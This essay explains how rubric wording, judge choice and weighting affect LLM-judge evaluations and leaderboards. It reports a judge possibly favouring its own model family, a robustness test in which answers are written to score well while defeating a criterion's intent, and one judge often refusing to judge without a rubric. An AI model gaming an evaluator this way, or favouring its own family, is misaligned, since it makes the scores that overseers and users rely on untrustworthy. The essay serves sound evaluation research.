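Evaluators often add detail to a rubric to make the same criteria clearer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested the effect of this in their other task, where the judges decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions were right. The judges were given the correct answers and averaged 96.5% accuracy.

The researchers defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long one, while accuracy hardly changed. The drop involves few verdicts, because an average judge made only about 21 errors in 600. Of those 21, about 17 would be wrongly accepted answers with the minimal prompt and about 11 with the long one. The long prompt added principles, examples and a step-by-step procedure, so it may have changed the standard as well as the wording.

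A more lenient judge doesn't necessarily produce a different ranking. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly, and the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share n of right ones. The model's measured accuracy is

a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f = f + a(1 − n − f).

If f and n are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the better model always scores higher. For example, if model A is right 80% of the time and model B 78%, a judge that accepts every right answer and a tenth of wrong ones gives them 82% and 80.2%. But if it accepts a quarter of B's wrong answers and only a tenth of A's, B leads by 83.5% to 82%.

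Judges may well be more lenient towards some models than others. All the answers in this task came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged them especially leniently. At least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers that it accepted. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may favour answers from its own model family, but they would need answers from other models to distinguish this from general leniency.

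In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) used three short rubrics for choosing between two answers. The standard rubric is to choose the better or correct option. The strict rubric adds that an answer with "any material factual or instruction-following error should lose", and the evidence-first rubric has the judge check facts and compliance before choosing. Five open-weight judges applied each rubric to 619 pairs of answers from two benchmarks, with each pair shown in both orders.

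The strict rubric could reasonably change some verdicts. In one pair, the user asked for an eight-character password, and one answer had ten characters. A judge using the standard rubric might accept the longer password as more secure, but the strict rubric doesn't allow that. Switching from the standard rubric to the evidence-first one is closer to a change of procedure, because the judge still has the same question to answer.

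Ba and colleagues scored the risk that a judge panel's majority verdict was wrong, based on how much verdicts changed across rubrics and answer orders, how uncertain the judges were, and how much they disagreed with each other. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the panel was wrong on 37% of all pairs but on only 24% of the half rated safest. On the other benchmark, the error rate was 21% for all pairs and 16% for the safest half. An evaluator could use such a score to choose which verdicts people should check. The study neither reports how many verdicts each rubric changed nor ranks chat models.

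### The rubric and the judge model compared

Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed one design choice at a time, so we can compare the rubric's influence with the judge model's. The table shows the average effect of each change.

| Change | Sentiment rating | Toxicity rating | Leniency about right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 points | 0.19 points | not tested |
| Detail in the prompt | 0.05 points | 0.15 points | 18.1 percentage points |
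| Reasoning effort | not tested | not tested | 2.3 percentage points |
| Judge model | 0.08 points | 0.15 points | 23.2 percentage points |

They conclude that the judge model is the main source of variation. The table supports this for sentiment and leniency, but on toxicity the scale had a larger average effect, mostly because of the scale from −3 to 3. Replacing the judge model switched the error between too high and too low in 83% of comparisons, while changing the scale or the prompt did so in 38% to 53%. On the 47 answers that were hardest to classify, ratings from two judge models with the same design differed 36.5% of the time, about twice as often as ratings from one model with two levels of prompt detail.

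These figures apply to rubrics with roughly the same meaning. Replacing the whole judge prompt, as Feuer and colleagues did on Arena-Hard, can have a much larger effect. Once evaluators have settled on a rubric's meaning, they should therefore usually test a second judge model before a second wording.

However, a single test can't show which judge is best. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked the ten judges by their agreement with people, once for each of 12 combinations of scale and prompt. On toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first under four combinations and ninth under two others.

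### When the judge ignores a real change

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping the same verdict when the rubric's meaning changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) tests for this by reversing the meaning of a criterion and leaving the answer unchanged. It uses 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, with answers from Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B wrote a reversed version of one criterion for each conversation, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each answer against both versions.

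Reversing the criterion reversed the verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. The judge marked both the criterion and its reverse as not met for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's, and both as met for only 0.8% and 3.1%. The judge therefore seems to have had a strong bias toward answering "not met", whatever the criterion was.

Some of these double failures could be correct. For example, an answer that mentions no dose meets neither "states the right starting dose" nor its reverse, "states a wrong starting dose". Only a strict negation, such as "does not state the right starting dose", guarantees that an answer meets exactly one version. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but such gaps could still explain part of the result.

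A companion test kept each criterion fixed and varied the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged both. In 37.7% of 493 pairs, the judge passed only the answer meant to meet the criterion, and in 17.8% it passed only the one meant to violate it. So many reversed verdicts suggest that the judge struggled to apply the criteria at all, or that some answers did not meet or violate them as intended.

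All the models in these tests were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the single judge dates from 2024. The result is a reason for caution about small judges, but it is weak evidence about the much larger models that current leaderboards use. It doesn't hold for all small judges, since the four that Weng and colleagues tested did respond when a safety policy became more lenient. Like most of the experiments on rewording, the reversal test measured single verdicts and did not rank models.

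Older evidence also suggests that judges can make little use of a rubric's details. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt that only asked for a quality score, one that named a criterion, and one that also defined the criterion and described each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the plain request, 0.468 with the named criterion and 0.469 with the full rubric. Llama-3-8B gained more from the full rubric, with its correlation rising from 0.294 to 0.352.

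GPT-4 Turbo may have ignored the definitions, or it may already have interpreted words such as "coherence" much as the human raters did. Reversing a definition would show which explanation is right, because a judge that ignored the definition would give the same verdict. The full rubric was more useful for stories, where the criteria included less standard qualities such as surprise. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the study compared their scores with people's but did not rank chat models.

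If an evaluator edits a criterion and the ranking stays the same, the judge may have scored the answers as if the criterion hadn't changed, so the result doesn't show that the models compare the same way by both standards.

### Averaging over versions, or fixing one

The simplest way to reduce bias from the order of score descriptions is to average the scores from several orders. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and clearly reduced it in none. Three orders gave 70% of the total benefit and five gave 87%, while running the same order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, but showing it a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

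Averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. But this takes two judge calls, and two calls in the same direction can also reduce noise. When every method used two calls, mixing directions did not clearly beat both same-direction alternatives in any of 20 tests. Its main advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to pick a direction.

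The choice of judge model was often a larger source of variation, and averaging over several judges helps address it. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, combining three different judges brought the average ratings 35% to 37% closer to the human ones.

Averaging scores over several versions of a prompt improves a ranking more when the gap between models varies more from version to version. Suppose model A is truly 0.1 points better than model B, and the measured gap varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation follows a normal curve, a single wording ranks B first 16% of the time. Averaging four independent wordings halves the standard deviation and reduces that chance to about 2%. Sending more requests with the same wording doesn't help, because the wording's bias affects all of them.

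An evaluator can get much of this benefit without extra judge calls by picking a wording at random for each request. The judge must use the same wording for every model's answer to a given request, or some models could get more lenient wordings than others. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the wordings share, such as a preference for long answers.

The alternative is to fix one version of the rubric. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called RULERS. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the judge applies that checklist unchanged to every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts then converts the results to the human scale.

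On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose from 0.44 with an ordinary prompt to 0.71 with RULERS, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. RULERS used 200 human scores that the ordinary prompt did not, though Hong and colleagues report that adjusting to these scores doesn't alone explain the gains. They also found that RULERS gave more stable scores when they reworded the original rubric without changing its meaning. On summaries, other methods agreed better with people when the judge was a Llama model. The tests covered essays, summaries and short descriptions of data, but did not rank chat models.

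Keeping the rubric unchanged makes a leaderboard repeatable and holds every model to the same text, but the chosen version may favour some models, and a different checklist drawn from the same rubric might favour others. An evaluator can write several versions in advance, keep them all unchanged, and publish how often the top model changes from one version to another.

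## How to tell whether a rubric is a good one

When two rubrics put different models first, an evaluator could choose the one that agrees better with people's preferences, the one that agrees better with tests that have right answers, or the one that better fits the leaderboard's stated purpose. These standards can lead to different choices, and more judge calls won't show which ranking to use.

### Agreement with human preferences

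Most developers of judge benchmarks check them against human preferences. They rank a set of models with the judge and present a high correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking as evidence that the benchmark works. The advantages are that Arena's votes come from people with their own requests and that nobody has to define quality first. A company that wants a chatbot the public will like has good reason to choose a rubric that predicts them.

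In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of evidence as convergent validity, where agreement with an established measure is a reason to trust a new measure of the same thing. They argue that it is weak evidence for LLM judges because the human judgments may not be valid themselves.

Chatbot Arena's voters don't have to explain their votes or apply any criteria. They may vote for accuracy, tone or length, or against a refusal. If an evaluator selects a rubric because it agrees with those votes, the rubric's scores reflect the same mixture of reasons, even if its text mentions only helpfulness and accuracy.

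Suppose the two answers are equally good in a third of comparisons, and voters pick the longer one 60% of the time. A judge that ignores length and picks at random agrees with voters on half of these pairs, while a judge that always picks the longer answer agrees on 60%. Deleting an instruction to ignore length could therefore raise overall agreement by 3.3 percentage points while making the rubric worse. Removing credit for justified refusals, which voters rarely prefer, could also raise agreement and make the rubric worse.

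Written criteria don't fully solve the problem, because researchers often change them. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three studies of LLM judges used the human fluency scores in SummEval. The original raters considered whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Of the three later studies, one kept that definition, one used its own with a scale from 1 to 3, and one gave no definition. A judge's scores could correlate with the human scores in all three studies without measuring quite the same quality.

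### What 85% agreement means

Evaluators also compare a judge's individual verdicts with people's. Some of that agreement is luck, since two raters who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

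*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including several released in 2026. The table shows how closely the verdicts of five of these judges matched expert preferences on MT-Bench and the correct labels on JudgeBench.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
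| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |

Across all 21 judges, agreement on MT-Bench was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If people chose each answer equally often and never declared a tie, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.70.

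Ties probably explain much of the rest. The agreement percentages exclude pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. If the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, Gemini's kappa of 0.511 would correspond to agreement on about 67% of all pairs. Its 85% agreement would then overstate its skill, because that figure omits ties and counts matches that happened by chance.

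Kappa can be very low when one label dominates, which is why *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out. Suppose people label 96 of 100 answers safe and four unsafe. A judge also labels four unsafe, but only two are the same ones. They agree on 96% of the answers, yet chance agreement is 0.96² + 0.04², or 92.3%, so kappa is only 0.48. The low kappa is useful because it reflects the judge missing half of the unsafe answers. But it depends on very few cases, and would be 0.74 if three of the four had matched. Evaluators should publish the counts for each label along with percent agreement and kappa.

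A judge's ranking also depends on whether it is scored against human preferences or correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A judge can therefore be good at predicting preferences and poor at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues compared the judges using a single pairwise prompt, so their results don't show which rubric would work best.

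### Agreement with tests that have right answers

A test with an answer key doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and a model can't raise its score by sounding confident. A leaderboard meant to identify the most capable models should broadly agree with such tests.

In 2024, Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena, and two collections of questions with known answers, LiveBench and HELM. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

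| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The two benchmarks with answer keys agreed closely with each other, as did the two based on preferences, but agreement between the two kinds was weaker. Chatbot Arena has no LLM judge, so its correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with the answer-key benchmarks suggest that some of the difference comes from using preferences or from the choice of requests. Arena-Hard's correlations were lower still, which could mean that its LLM judge's biases added to the difference.

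But eight models are too few to be confident of that. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.51 over eight models is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9. The difference between 0.51 for Arena-Hard and 0.65 for Chatbot Arena could easily be due to chance.

Feuer and colleagues found stronger evidence by comparing models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer that raters prefer. They tested the models on SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. For one version of Llama-3-8B, preference training raised the Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8 and the safety score from 43.9 to 48.9, but lowered the world knowledge score from 23.6 to 21.8. Two other versions also gained on Arena-Hard and lost one to two points on world knowledge. So a large gain on Arena-Hard is poor evidence that a model knows more.

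This doesn't prove that Arena-Hard's rubric is faulty. Preference training may have made the answers clearer or better organised, and a quiz can't measure either. A lower quiz score also doesn't show that the answers to Arena-Hard's own requests contained more errors. There would be little reason to use a judge if its leaderboard matched LiveBench's exactly.

A low correlation between the leaderboard and the quiz reveals a fault only if both should be measuring the same quality. An evaluator could look for the cause by having experts check a sample of the answers that the judge compared. If the rubric puts correctness first but the judge often prefers answers with serious errors, the rubric or the judge has failed. If the preferred answers are just as correct as the others but easier to follow, the leaderboard is measuring something that the quiz leaves out.

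JudgeBench is a ready-made version of this check, built from pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The best judges of 2026 do far better on it than GPT-4o, so a current judge might also bring Arena-Hard's ranking closer to those of LiveBench and HELM. However, requests for writing such as a condolence letter or an advertising slogan have no answer key.

### Fidelity to a stated purpose

An evaluator who relies on votes has to decide whose votes count, and one who relies on right answers has to decide which tests matter. Both decisions depend on what the leaderboard is for. Evaluators should therefore choose between rubrics based on that purpose, using votes and right answers as evidence where they are relevant to it.

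Suppose an electronics shop wants to rank models for answering customers. It wants a model that gives the correct policy, solves simple problems in one reply, and passes complaints to staff. A rubric that mentions only accuracy and friendliness leaves out the last two aims, so it lacks what Chehbouni and colleagues call content validity. If the rubric covers all three aims but the judge gives polite replies higher marks for policy, which is a halo effect, the scores lack discriminant validity.

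A rubric's purpose can also show that users' preferences are the wrong standard for judging it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Its seven criteria include whether a reply stigmatises the user, validates a delusion, or fails to refer the user to help. A user might well prefer a reply that validates their delusion. The study instead compares the judges with a consensus of human raters. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but on single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A judge with a high average kappa could therefore still fail on the most important criterion.

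The main objection to judging a rubric by its purpose is that the purpose can be too vague to settle which rubric is better. Almost any rubric fits "find the most useful assistant". A developer could also describe a purpose that suits its own model after seeing the results. Evaluators should therefore write down a purpose specific enough to rule out some rubrics before they judge any answers. They also need to test the judge, because a rubric that matches its purpose on paper can still produce poor verdicts.

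### PReMISE: an audit for rubrics

In PReMISE, Roy and colleagues audit a rubric together with the judge that uses it. The audit has four parts:

- Structure: three models check whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, avoids contradictions, has clear limits, and is concrete enough for a judge to apply to the conversation.
- Reliability: the researchers measure how well different judges agree, how often reruns change a verdict, and how much paraphrasing a criterion changes the scores.
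- Preference fit: they measure how well the rubric explains people's preferences, including how often a judge using it picks the answer that people preferred.
- Robustness: one model writes answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. The researchers count those that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as violations.

The preferences came from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3, and an expert subset of Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of answers to develop a rubric and up to 3,000 others to test it. The judges in the preference test were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5, and Qwen3-32B.

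PReMISE can also write rubrics. A model lists 5 to 15 differences between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, and the method merges similar differences into about 20 reusable criteria. But a criterion can distinguish two answers without predicting which one people prefer. For example, the answers in many pairs differ in length, even if the longer one wins only half the time. Roy and colleagues therefore kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, which raised the judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

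That gain is smaller than it seems, because it is measured against PReMISE's own first rubric. The researchers also tested the three judges without a rubric, using two prompt formats for each. In one of these six setups, DeepSeek-V3 often refused to answer without a rubric. Across the other five, average accuracy was 68.7% without a rubric and 68.5% with the improved one. The selection step seems to have removed the harm done by the first rubric without making the judges better at predicting preferences than they were with no rubric.

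A judge that already shares the raters' tastes may not need a rubric to predict their choices, but it still needs one when it's meant to judge by something other than those tastes. Roy and colleagues say PReMISE isn't meant for rubrics that should override preferences, such as those that set a minimum standard of safety.

The robustness test is more closely tied to purpose, because it checks whether an answer can score high while defeating the criterion's aim. Attacks on the first rubric succeeded 46.4% of the time. The researchers then revised its criteria, for example by adding that citing paper titles without discussing their content doesn't demonstrate expertise. The success rate fell to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (from 0.531 to 0.519, where 1 is perfect). These rates are approximate, because in a check of 42 cases, people confirmed only 16 of the 22 violations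 that the verifying model reported.

Roy and colleagues also audited five other methods of producing rubrics, and none was best on every measure. Rubrics from one of them, Inverse CAI, had the second-highest agreement between judges but the highest rate of successful attacks, at 51.7%, so judges who agree may all be fooled by the same answers.

### Rubrics written by models

Language models can produce sensible-looking criteria for almost any purpose, but other models may not apply them consistently. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote rubrics of five to eight criteria for four tasks and then scored texts with them. Depending on the model, task and prompt, 20% to 100% of the distinct criteria matched ones that people had written.

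The researchers then had all five models apply rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama to two of the tasks. The table shows how well the models agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Criterion | Llama's rubric | GPT-4o's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation | Coherence | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Casual conversation | Relevance | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Biomedical summaries | Accuracy | 0.00 | 0.11 |
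| Biomedical summaries | Relevance | −0.04 | 0.18 |

Given the same instructions for biomedical summaries, the judge models' judgments of accuracy agreed little better than chance. A rubric that includes accuracy may therefore produce quite different rankings with different judges.

The judge model's knowledge may matter more than who wrote the rubric. With human-written rubrics, the models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 on conversations but only −0.09 to 0.30 on biomedical summaries, possibly because the models lacked the knowledge to judge the summaries. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

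### What a leaderboard should publish

Readers can assess a rubric only if they can see it. A leaderboard should state its purpose and publish the full judge prompt, including the definitions, any weights, the scale, and any versions for particular types of request. It should also give each model's score on every criterion, with margins of error, and the ranking produced by a second judge model from another developer.

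Outsiders can check whether a rubric fits its purpose only if it is public. A public rubric may be easier to exploit, and Roy and colleagues found that specific criteria gave attackers a clearer target than broad ones. Keeping some of the test requests private and replacing them regularly is a better protection than keeping the rubric secret.

Evaluators should also publish how they tested the judge. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa alongside raw agreement, testing the answers in both orders, running each judgment at least three times, and using one benchmark based on preferences and another based on correctness. Repeated runs alone can mislead. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge they tested, with a reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest preference for answers in one position.

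A leaderboard should include the range of criterion weights over which its top model stays first. The evaluator can calculate this range by finding the weights at which each pair of models ties.

| Model | Correctness, judge 1 | Clarity, judge 1 | Correctness, judge 2 | Clarity, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| B | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| C | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

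With judge 1, B leads with 4.35, ahead of C with 4.30 and A with 4.15. Let w be the weight of clarity and 1 − w the weight of correctness. A and B tie when 0.3(1 − w) = 0.7w, which gives w = 0.30. B and C tie when 0.5(1 − w) = 0.4w, which gives w ≈ 0.56. The same calculation for judge 2 gives the last column below.

| Model in first place | Weight of clarity, judge 1 | Weight of clarity, judge 2 |
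|---|---|---|
| A | below 0.30 | below 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 to 0.56 | never |
| C | above 0.56 | above 0.40 |

No score differs by more than 0.2 between the judges, yet B never comes first with judge 2. Even with judge 1, B would only tie with C at the published weights if its advantage in correctness were 0.4 instead of 0.5. B's first place therefore depends on both the judge and the weights. For a reader who weights clarity below 0.30, A is the better choice with either judge.

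With more than two criteria, the evaluator can vary one weight at a time and keep the others in the same proportion to each other. That won't cover every combination, so the leaderboard should also let readers enter their own weights.
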